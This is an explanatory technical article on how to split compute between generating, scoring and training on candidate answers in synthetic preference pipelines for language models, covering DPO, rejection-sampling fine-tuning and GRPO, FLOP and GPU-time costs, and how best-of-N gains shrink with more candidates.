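# Splitting compute between sampling candidates and training on them in synthetic preference pipelines

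## What is a synthetic preference pipeline, and what has to be divided?

A synthetic preference pipeline improves a language model with training data that the model largely produces itself. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, an automatic scorer rates them, and the model trains on the answers that a selection rule picks. Developers use such pipelines in post-training, the stage after the initial training on a large body of text, to make a model more helpful in conversation or more accurate at mathematics and code. The data is called "synthetic" because people don't write or rank it by hand. The scorer has often learned from human judgments, but nobody needs to read the answers that go into training.

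*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models, describes a large example with six rounds of post-training, each using new human annotations and new synthetic data from the latest models. A team with a fixed amount of computing time has to divide it among writing answers, rating them and training on them.

### One prompt through one round

Given the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue," the policy (the model being trained, with W parameters) writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The policy draws each token at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so N runs on the same prompt give N different answers. These answers are called candidates, or "rollouts" in reinforcement learning papers.

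The scorer comes next, and has V parameters if it is a model. For an open-ended prompt like this one, it is usually a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number for quality. It is trained on pairs of answers with the better one marked, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. Under the usual formula, a difference of zero means either answer is equally likely to be preferred, and a difference of one means the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance. Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, because adding ten points to all of them changes none of the predictions. A general language model can also act as judge, and a program can score answers when the prompt has a checkable answer. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues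 (2025) used a program that checks the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem against a reference answer, recognizes that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same, and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.

Suppose N is five and the reward model gives the candidates 5, 8, 4, 2 and 6. A selection rule then decides which of them the policy trains on. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional rule, which forms a preference pair from the highest-scoring candidate (here the 8) as the "chosen" answer and the lowest-scoring one (here the 2) as the "rejected" answer. Gradient updates then adjust the policy's parameters in small steps to lower a loss computed from the selected answers. That completes a round, and the next one samples from the updated policy.

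### Three ways of using the candidates

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pair, here the candidates that scored 8 and 2. For one pair the loss, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues defined it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a reference model, normally the policy before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability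 to the rejected answer's rises above its value under the reference model. Pairs the policy orders wrongly get the most weight in the update.

This formula does not include the scores themselves, so it treats a pair scored 8 and 2 exactly as it would a pair scored 8 and 7. The loss can also fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability drops faster, because only the gap between the two counts. The Llama 3 team added a term to prevent this. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the same kind of term on mathematics and found no benefit, which they attributed to the chosen answers not losing much probability in their runs.

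DPO's original appeal was that it needs no separate reward model, because a policy trained with it implicitly defines one. Most pipelines still use a separate scorer, and some evidence supports this. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the implicit reward model was less accurate than a separate one at telling good answers from bad on unfamiliar data, by three percentage points on average and seven at worst.

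Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) discards the losers and trains the policy to imitate the winners by raising the probability of each token in them. Its loss has no term that lowers the probability of wrong answers. In the example, it would train on the candidate that scored 8. With a checker, there may be many winners. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school word problem, kept the correct ones, and then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, about 53 of the 100 solutions were correct, but only about five of those were distinct. Training on the distinct solutions raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

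Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the whole group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The five scores above have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the candidates get weights of 0, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. Training raises the probability of candidates with positive weights and lowers that of candidates with negative ones, in proportion to the weights. The candidate that scored 5 contributes nothing here, though it took compute to produce, like the others. Lanchantin and colleagues use a version that subtracts the average without dividing.

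When a checker marks candidates right or wrong, a prompt gives no training signal if all N candidates are right or all are wrong, because GRPO's weights are all zero and DPO has no pair to train on. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts, which removed roughly half of each batch in their mathematics data. Sampling the skipped candidates still took as much compute as sampling the useful ones.

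### How the methods developed

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N, which doesn't train the policy. When a user asks a question, the system draws N candidates and returns the one the scorer rates highest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used best-of-N with reward models trained on human comparisons of summaries, alongside reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trying outputs and receiving rewards. *WebGPT* (2021) applied best-of-N to question answering with 4, 16 or 64 candidates. The method is easy to run, but the system must generate N answers to every new question. Training on the best candidates moves this extra sampling into the training stage. *Llama 2* (2023) did this for a chat model. Meta's team sampled with its largest model, fine-tuned on the best candidates, and repeated this over successive versions. For the first four versions, it was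 the only method of this kind they used. DPO appeared the same year, initially for fixed sets of human-labelled pairs. Researchers soon began to run it in rounds with fresh candidates, which is called iterative DPO. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a model of 8 billion parameters reached a length-controlled win rate (a measure explained below) of 31.3% with iterative DPO, against 22.5% with ordinary DPO. GRPO also appeared in 2024, and with checkable rewards it became the common choice for models that reason at length before answering.

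### Drift and stale data

Training moves the policy away from the starting model. The distance is usually measured by the KL divergence. To estimate it, we sample answers from the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. Identical models have a KL divergence of zero. A value of 5 means that the trained policy's answers are typically about 150 times as probable as they were under the starting model, which is a small average change per token when an answer has several hundred tokens.

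Distance matters because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained several policies against one reward model, with a different limit on drift for each, and asked people to judge the results. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with more, human preference fell while the reward model's predictions stayed high, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. Most pipelines guard against this overoptimization by penalizing KL divergence, either with an explicit term, as in GRPO, or through β in the DPO loss.

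Candidates are on-policy when they come from the current policy. As the policy drifts, they become stale, meaning that they come from an earlier version. Lanchantin and colleagues describe staleness by s, the number of gradient updates between refreshes of the sampling model. At s = 1 all data are on-policy, and training is "online". If the sampling model never changes, training is "offline", and they call the range in between "semi-online". Stale candidates are convenient because a team can generate them in bulk beforehand and reuse them, but as training proceeds they look less and less like the answers the policy would now give.

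### Measuring the result

For mathematics and code, the outcome measure is accuracy on problems that were not in the training set. There is little dispute about what this measure means, but it is noisy on small tests, so Lanchantin and colleagues averaged accuracy over 50 generated solutions per problem.

Open-ended answers are harder to score. Papers in this literature often report the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction, and a judging language model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Judges favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one model's win rate rose from 22.9% when they asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked for detail.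 To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. The correction narrowed the same model's range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

The corrected measure's rankings also had a correlation of 0.98 with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) later found that the correlation had fallen since release for every such benchmark, with AlpacaEval among the worst affected. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that the preferences of judging models did not correlate with concrete tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, because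 the judges gave more weight to style than to facts.

The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on chat prompts alone, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.3% to 60.1%, while accuracy on Math500, a standard set of mathematics problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The size of the gain also depended on the judge, and with a different one the same trained model's win rate was 83.1%. So the division of the budget that is best for win rate need not be best for accuracy, and a result about one is at most weak evidence about the other.

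### The allocation problem

A team that has settled on a policy and a method can still vary at least six quantities:

- the number of prompts
- N, the number of candidates per prompt
- the number of rounds
- the number of epochs, meaning passes over the same data
- V, the size of the scorer
- the length of the answers

These choices affect different parts of the compute budget. Raising N adds sampling and scoring, but under DPO it doesn't add training, because there is still one pair per prompt. Another epoch adds only training. A larger scorer increases only the compute used for scoring, while longer answers increase the compute for all three. Splitting a fixed number of prompts over more rounds adds very little computation, but sampling and training then have to wait for each other.

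The allocation problem is then to choose these quantities so that the final policy is as good as possible, subject to

sampling cost + scoring cost + training cost ≤ budget

with all the costs in one unit, either hours of hardware time or FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). "As good as possible" has to refer to one of the outcome measures above, applied to prompts outside the training set. The score from the pipeline's own reward model will not do, because overoptimization can raise it while quality falls.

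Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, state the problem most explicitly, for GRPO-style training with right-or-wrong rewards. They maximize performance over the number of prompts per batch, the number of candidates per prompt (N) and the number of gradient updates, keeping the product of the three within a fixed budget of candidates. With 32 prompts per batch, about a million candidates allow 4,096 updates at N = 8 or 64 updates at N = 512. The choice is between many updates on noisy comparisons and a few on precise ones, and there is no reason to expect the two to work equally well.

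Counting candidates is a sensible simplification for GRPO, which trains on every candidate it samples, so sampling and training compute rise together. For DPO and RFT, it leaves out most of the problem of how to divide compute. A team that samples 64 candidates and trains on one pair discards the other 62, and it could have used that compute for more prompts, another epoch or a better scorer. Comparing those options requires knowing how much compute each stage uses.

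## What does each stage cost?

Almost all of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding the results. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass, which computes the prediction for the next token, takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. This holds whether the policy is generating the token or a reward model is processing it. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, put that at about twice the compute of a forward pass, which brings training to about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token.

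### Arithmetic per prompt

Suppose the sampling model has W parameters, the reward model has V parameters, and every answer has L tokens. Sampling N candidates for a prompt then takes 2WLN FLOPs. Scoring them takes 2VLN FLOPs, because the reward model processes each answer once. Scoring with a program that compares final answers takes almost no compute.

DPO trains on one pair, which has 2L tokens, so each of E epochs costs 12WL. The loss also needs the reference model's probabilities. *ORPO* (2024), which proposes a preference loss without a reference model, counts four forward passes per pair in DPO, since the policy and the reference model each process both answers. But the reference model never changes, so a team can run it once, store the probabilities and reuse them in later epochs. This adds 4WL, and the cost per prompt is

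sampling 2WLN + scoring 2VLN + training (12E + 4)WL

Take a reward model the same size as the policy (V = W) and a single epoch (E = 1). Sampling and scoring together cost 4WLN and training costs 16WL, so the two are equal at N = 4. The team in the last section that sampled 64 candidates and trained on one pair would do 94% of its arithmetic before the first gradient update. In general, the break-even number of candidates is

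N = (6E + 2)W / (W + V)

When the reward model is the same size as the policy (V = W), the break-even number of candidates rises to 7 for two epochs and 10 for three. With a checker instead of a reward model, it is 8 for one epoch. If the reward model has nine times as many parameters as the policy, break-even falls to 0.8, so sampling and scoring even two candidates, the fewest that can form a pair, takes more compute than training on them. At break-even the two stages use equal compute, but whether to stop sampling there depends on how much further candidates improve the policy.

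RFT trains on less data, so it reaches break-even at a smaller N. Imitating one winner for one epoch takes 6WL, which equals sampling and scoring at N = 1.5 when V = W, or at N = 3 with a checker. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics pipeline drew 100 samples per problem and found about five distinct correct solutions, so for each problem it used roughly 200WL on sampling and 30WL on each epoch of training. The imbalance is larger for hard problems. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) points out that if the policy needs R attempts to produce one correct solution, that solution takes 2WLR to sample. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, sampling takes 200WL to produce a single answer that takes 6WL to train on.

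### GRPO's different balance

Because GRPO trains on every candidate, each sampled token takes 2W to generate and 6W to train on, plus 2W if a KL penalty requires a reference model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a total of 8W without a reference model and 10W with one. Some implementations also run the policy over the finished answers to record the probabilities it gave them before the update. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 12W when this is a separate pass. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) gives 10W, which includes the extra policy pass but no reference model. *sGPO* (2026) notes that software overhead raises the effective figure further.

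When a checker scores the candidates, generation accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of GRPO's arithmetic, regardless of the number of candidates per prompt (N). In a worked example with a 4-billion-parameter policy and 32 candidates per prompt, *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) estimates 0.349 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOPs) for generation and 1.072 for updates, so updates account for about three quarters of the total.

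The number of candidates is a poor guide to compute use when methods differ. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the parameters and scores the resulting answers, without computing a gradient. Evolution strategies drew 90,000 candidates per run and GRPO only 19,200. GRPO still used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations in total, because each of its tokens required five times as many and its answers were longer.

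### What the formulas leave out

The formulas leave out the compute needed to process the prompt. Sampling software can process a prompt once and share the result among all N candidates, while scoring and training usually process it again with each answer. Prompt processing hardly matters for a short question with a long solution. In the 4-billion-parameter example above, prompts made up only about 2% of the tokens in the updates. It matters a great deal when the model works as an agent, using tools over many turns. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run of over 100 million candidates in which each new turn resubmitted the conversation so far. The serving software reused stored results for more than 94% of this input, but the remaining input tokens still outnumbered the generated ones through much of the run.

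In a mixture-of-experts model such as Beam, each token passes through only some parts of the network, so W is the number of parameters used per token when calculating arithmetic and the total number when calculating memory. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters per token.

The other omission is attention, the operation that lets each token use information from earlier tokens. The compute it needs per token grows with the length of the text. For a typical model with 8 billion parameters (32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide), attention adds less than 2% to the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer but about 50% for a 32,000-token one. It increases sampling and training compute by similar proportions, so it raises total compute more than it shifts the break-even point.

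### Why generation takes longer than its arithmetic

By these counts, GRPO should spend most of its time on updates, but in most reported runs it doesn't, because GPUs do arithmetic much faster in training than in generation. In training, the whole answer already exists, so a GPU can process all its tokens in parallel, and each parameter it reads from memory is used for thousands of tokens. In generation, the policy has to finish each token before starting the next, so for a single answer the GPU has to read every parameter from memory for each token.

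An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from memory and can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. An 8-billion-parameter policy takes up 16 gigabytes at that precision, so reading it once takes nearly 5 milliseconds. The chip could do almost 5 trillion operations in that time, but generating one token takes only 16 billion, about 0.3% of that.

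Batching reduces the waste, but long answers limit how much it can help. If the GPU generates 100 answers side by side, one reading of the parameters serves 100 tokens. But each answer needs its own cache of intermediate results for attention, which the GPU has to store and read at every step. For an 8-billion-parameter model with the Llama 3 architecture, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 10,000-token answer. A dozen such caches require as much reading as the parameters do, and about fifty would fill the remaining memory of an 80-gigabyte H100.

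Measurements fit this account. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In a two-hour benchmark with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, generation used only 1% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed but 43% of their memory bandwidth. Pretraining, on different hardware, reached 41% to 43% of peak arithmetic speed. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) also found that generation required substantially more computing resources than a forward and backward pass, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and batches of 128 sequences for both.

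Scoring with an ordinary reward model, like training, can process all of an answer's tokens in one parallel pass because the answer is already complete. A judge that writes out its reasoning has to generate that text token by token. Sampling and scoring use the same number of FLOPs when V = W, but sampling takes much longer.

The break-even formula can take this into account. Let s be the number of times longer a FLOP takes in generation than in scoring or training. For DPO with V = W and one epoch, sampling and scoring take as long as training when

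N = 8 / (1 + s)

At s = 1 this gives the earlier answer of 4. At s = 3 it gives 2, and at any higher value every possible pair takes longer to produce than to train on. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026), which describes a system that runs generation and training on the same GPUs at once, reports measurements from an H100 server. The units that do matrix arithmetic were active 10% of the time during generation and 56% during training. This suggests that s is about 5.6, although activity is only a proxy for arithmetic done.

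With that value, generation should take about 58% of the time in GRPO with a reference model, although it is only 20% of the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues measured 52% to 59% for three workloads on H100s.

### Stragglers and idle learners

Candidates in the same batch differ widely in length. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *SortedRL* that 80% of the answers in a batch of 512 ended within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% could reach the length limit. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, the GPUs that generated the short answers sit idle until the few long ones finish.

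Olmo 3's figures show how large this loss can be. The mean answer was 14,628 tokens and the maximum about 32,000. Waiting for the longest answer in each batch before starting the next would waste up to 54% of the generating capacity. The Olmo team instead used continuous batching, which starts a new answer as soon as any answer finishes, and sent updated parameters to the generating GPUs without stopping them. Together with better coordination between processes, these changes raised generation from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second on the same hardware, which cut GPU time per token by 70% without changing the arithmetic per token.

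Continuous batching can't remove the wait when training is strictly synchronous, because no new work can start until the update is done. Zhang and colleagues reduced this wait by queuing more prompts than the GPUs could process at once and updating on the short answers first, which cut idle time during generation from 74% to less than 6%. When the longer answers carry over from one update to the next, some of the training data is stale.

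The GPUs that update the model, called the learner, can also be idle. The Olmo 3 run for the 32-billion-parameter model used 8 servers for training and 20 for generation, each with eight H100s. The learner spent 75% of its time waiting for candidates. In a run that Ettinger and colleagues call broadly representative, an average step took 1,000 seconds, and the learner was busy for 125 of them. Generation would have had to be more than eight times faster for training to become the bottleneck.

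### Measured shares

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that they used about 5 times as much compute on generation as on training for the 32-billion-parameter model and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both figures are supposed to exclude the learner's idle time. The smaller model had 7 servers for generation and 2 for training. The training servers were busy a quarter of the time, which amounts to half a server, and 7 divided by 0.5 is 14, matching the published figure. The same calculation for the larger model gives 10, so the published 5 is probably too low or rests on an adjustment that the report doesn't explain. The team also hadn't tuned its learner for speed, and a faster one would have raised both ratios.

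In its run on about 10,500 GPUs, Reflection AI assigned between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs to generation for each one assigned to training. The comparable figures for Olmo 3 are 2.5 and 3.5.

Other studies measure how much of each step's elapsed time each stage takes in synchronous training, where the stages run one after another. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) divide a step into generation, scoring, the update and the transfer of new parameters to the generating GPUs. Over the first 60 steps of a run based on production traffic, generation took 49% of the time, or 58% in a variant with long reasoning. They also cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%, and attribute their lower figures to shorter answers. Zhang and colleagues report that generation takes up to 70% of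 the time when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown, which covers synchronous GRPO-style training of Qwen3 models on eight workloads. "Thinking" models reason at length before answering, and "switching" is the time spent moving parameters between the training and generation software.

| Policy and task | GPU | Mean answer (tokens) | Generation | Training | Switching |
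|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base, mathematics | A800 | 658 | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| 8B thinking, mathematics | A800 | 9,405 | 70% | 28% | 1% |
| 8B thinking, code | A800 | 2,980 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 14B thinking, code | H100 | 2,380 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 8B base, mathematics | RTX 4090 | 656 | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| 14B thinking, mathematics | H100 | 8,516 | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| 14B non-thinking, mathematics | H100 | 1,600 | 52% | 42% | 7% |
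| 8B base, code | RTX 4090 | 70 | 32% | 47% | 21% |

On the A800, generation's share barely changed as mean answer length rose from 658 to 9,405 tokens, because longer answers also take longer to train on. The type of GPU and the number of answers in a batch also affect the share, so a measurement from one system is a weak predictor for another, even with the same model and task.

These measurements all come from reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. A DPO pipeline trains on two of its N candidates instead of all N, so generation should take a larger share of GPU time. Under the cost model, that share is about 74% with N = 8, V = W, one epoch and s = 5.6. But a team that samples a whole round in bulk can keep its batches full, which would lower both s and generation's share.

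### When updates take longer

The last row of the table reverses the usual order. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a stronger reversal in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, when they used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to call software tools over several turns of conversation. Updates took three to five times as long as generation, and already took longer at four candidates per prompt.

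Liu and colleagues give two reasons. Outputs are much shorter in tool calling than in mathematics, since a call may need only a function name and a few values. Their pipeline also splits each conversation into one training example per step. Each example includes the conversation up to that point, so the learner processes the same history many times.

Suppose that the history and tool descriptions take up 3,000 tokens and each of four candidates adds 100. If the software reads the history once and shares it across candidates, generation processes 3,400 tokens, which takes 6,800W FLOPs. The update processes the history again with every candidate, so it handles 12,400 tokens and takes 74,400W FLOPs. The ratio is about 11 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 under the formula that leaves out prompts. Generation is still slower per FLOP, but it has so few tokens to write one after another that it takes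 less time than the update. The short-answer workload in the table is consistent with this, since about two thirds of the tokens in each step belonged to prompts.

Liu and colleagues also found that update time grew much faster than generation time as they raised the number of candidates, as the hardware account predicts. When generating a small batch, the GPU has to read the parameters however many candidates share that read, so an extra candidate adds little time. Training speed is limited by arithmetic, so each extra candidate adds its full computation time.

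### Which unit to use

FLOPs are useful for comparing methods and making forecasts for larger models because they don't depend on the GPU or on how well a team's software uses it. They are a poor basis for dividing up a cluster. For GRPO with a checker, FLOPs alone would suggest using at least three GPUs for updates for every one that generates. The Olmo team and Reflection AI used roughly the opposite ratio.

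GPU-hours are the better unit for deciding how to split compute, measured on the team's own system with answers of realistic length. The count should include idle GPUs, since a GPU reserved for the learner isn't available for generation while it waits. Recording busy time separately also helps distinguish a learner that is idle for three quarters of the run from one that is fully occupied, even if both have eight servers.

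Elapsed time matters when there is a deadline or when each experiment must finish before the next can begin. It can change a lot even if the FLOPs don't. Ettinger and colleagues' first training run for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 15 days, and a repeat on improved software reached similar performance in 6 days.

Money is the natural unit when the resources differ in kind, for example when a team could generate on cheaper GPUs or pay an outside company's model to judge the answers. Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, extending their best 32-billion-parameter run for 21 days on 224 GPUs cost about $226,000. If the learner was idle 75% of the time throughout, about $48,000 of that was spent on its idle time. With an outside judge, a team usually can't count FLOPs, and the number of candidates may understate the bill. In *Evaluation and Restoration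 of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, there were more calls to the judge than candidates, because some answers needed two calls and failed calls had to be repeated.

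## How much does each extra candidate improve the best one?

Each candidate for a prompt takes about the same compute to generate, but later ones add less. A ninth candidate raises the best score only if it beats the first eight. All nine come from the same distribution, so the chance of that is one in nine, and when a late candidate does win, the margin is usually small. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) proved in *ABoN* that the expected best score is concave in the number of candidates, N, for any score distribution with a finite average, so no candidate adds more on average than the one before it.

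### When a reward model scores the candidates

How fast the gains shrink depends on the distribution of scores. If a prompt's scores are roughly normal (bell-shaped), standard statistical tables give the rate. The figures below are in standard deviations of that prompt's scores.

| Candidates (N) | Expected best, above the mean | Added by one more candidate | Expected gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
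| 1 | 0 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.282 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.134 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.104 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.061 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.028 | 3.53 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.013 | 4.14 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.006 | 4.69 |

The expected best score grows roughly as √(2 ln N). The chance that a normal draw lands more than z standard deviations above the mean falls about as fast as e^(−z²/2), and the best of N draws tends to be near the level that one draw in N exceeds. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N). For the values of N above 1 in the table, this formula is too high by roughly 0.6, but its slope is about right. The slope implies that the next candidate adds about 1/(N√(2 ln N)) standard deviations, which is 0.061 at N = 8. Growth is so slow that 28 candidates put the expected best two standard deviations above the mean, but reaching three takes about 440.

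A preference pair uses the best and worst candidates in the pool. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the worst candidate is on average as far below the mean as the best is above it, so the average gap between them is twice the best candidate's average distance from the mean (*Order statistics for normal distributions*, 2022). Factories use the same numbers to estimate a product's variability from the range of a small sample, and *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists them for samples of up to 25. The pair scored 8 and 2 in the earlier example is three standard deviations apart, somewhat more than the average gap for five candidates.

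A wider gap makes the label on the pair more reliable, as long as the reward model is accurate. Suppose one standard deviation equals one point of reward. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.13 points means a 76% chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer, and a gap of 2.85 points means a 95% chance.

Sampling compute grows faster than the expected gap as candidates are added. For DPO with one epoch and a reward model the size of the policy, a prompt with N candidates takes (4N + 16)WL FLOPs in total. Going from two candidates to four raises that total by a third and the expected gap by 83%. Going from 8 to 16 raises the total by two thirds and the gap by only 24%. The extra 32WL FLOPs would also be enough for a new prompt with four candidates, whose pair would have an expected gap of 2.06.

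Real scores are only roughly normal. Raman and colleagues combined four language models with three reward models and found smooth distributions with a few peaks, some of them skewed. Extra candidates raise the best score by more than in the table if the distribution has a long upper tail, and by less if scores bunch up near a ceiling. The gain also depends on the standard deviation. If the policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, even 32 candidates will not produce one that is much better.

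### When a program checks the answers

A checker returns only right or wrong, so best-of-N succeeds if at least one candidate is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Coverage, or pass@N, is the average of this quantity over a set of problems. The formula gives very different curves for easy and hard problems.

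| Candidates (N) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 2% |
| 4 | 94% | 4% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 8% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% |

On the easier problem, extra candidates add almost nothing after the eighth. On the harder one, each early candidate adds nearly one percentage point to the chance of success, and it takes 69 candidates to reach 50%. From the seventh candidate on, each one adds more on the harder problem than on the easier one.

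DPO and GRPO need both a right and a wrong candidate for each problem, and N samples include both with probability 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. With eight candidates, this is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails are rarely useful for these methods.

Because p varies across problems, the average over a set improves much more slowly than any single problem does. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, but as the easy problems are solved, the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average failure rate is 1/(N + 1), so cutting failures to a tenth takes about ten times as many candidates. More generally, if the density of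 problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as N^(−b). Data from small models on 128 competition mathematics problems fitted this account. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the result as a plateau, because each newly solved problem often takes exponentially more compute once the easy ones are solved.

This suggests giving problems different numbers of candidates. In an example from Raman and colleagues, each candidate has a 0.95 chance of solving one prompt and a 0.05 chance of solving another. Drawing 25 candidates for each solves 1.72 of the two prompts on average. Drawing 10 for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever is still unsolved raises that to 1.87 with the same total of 50 candidates. The savings on real prompts are smaller. With reward-model scores on AlpacaEval prompts, the adaptive method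 was competitive with equal allocation on a 20% larger budget. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) tests a controller that sets the number of candidates for each question, up to eight. With one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the controller used 14.5% fewer samples than a fixed eight on competition mathematics but lost 1.8 points of accuracy. On grade-school problems it used 3.9% fewer and gained half a point, which is well within the noise.

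### How far selection moves the policy

Picking the best of N candidates is equivalent to sampling once from a better policy. The KL divergence between that policy and the starting one measures how large a change training would have to make to reproduce the effect.

To calculate it, let u be the probability that a fresh draw scores lower than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N u^(N−1), because any of the N can be the best and the other N − 1 must all fall below it. This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the selected answers gives

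KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Many papers had treated the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is close to exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long answers, but can be far too high when there are few possible answers. For example, if a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large N becomes.

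Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound under weaker assumptions and showed how KL divergence limits gains in score. When scores are normally distributed, no policy at a given KL divergence can raise the mean score by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. The table compares that limit with what best-of-N achieves.

| Candidates (N) | KL at most | Largest gain possible at that KL | Gain from best-of-N |
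|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |

Best-of-N gets 91% to 93% of the largest gain possible for the same amount of drift, so it is a nearly optimal training target. The drift is also small. At N = 8, the selected answers are typically about 3.3 times as probable under the new policy as under the old one, which is an average change of about 0.2% per token over a 500-token answer. Even at N = 64, the factor is only about 24.

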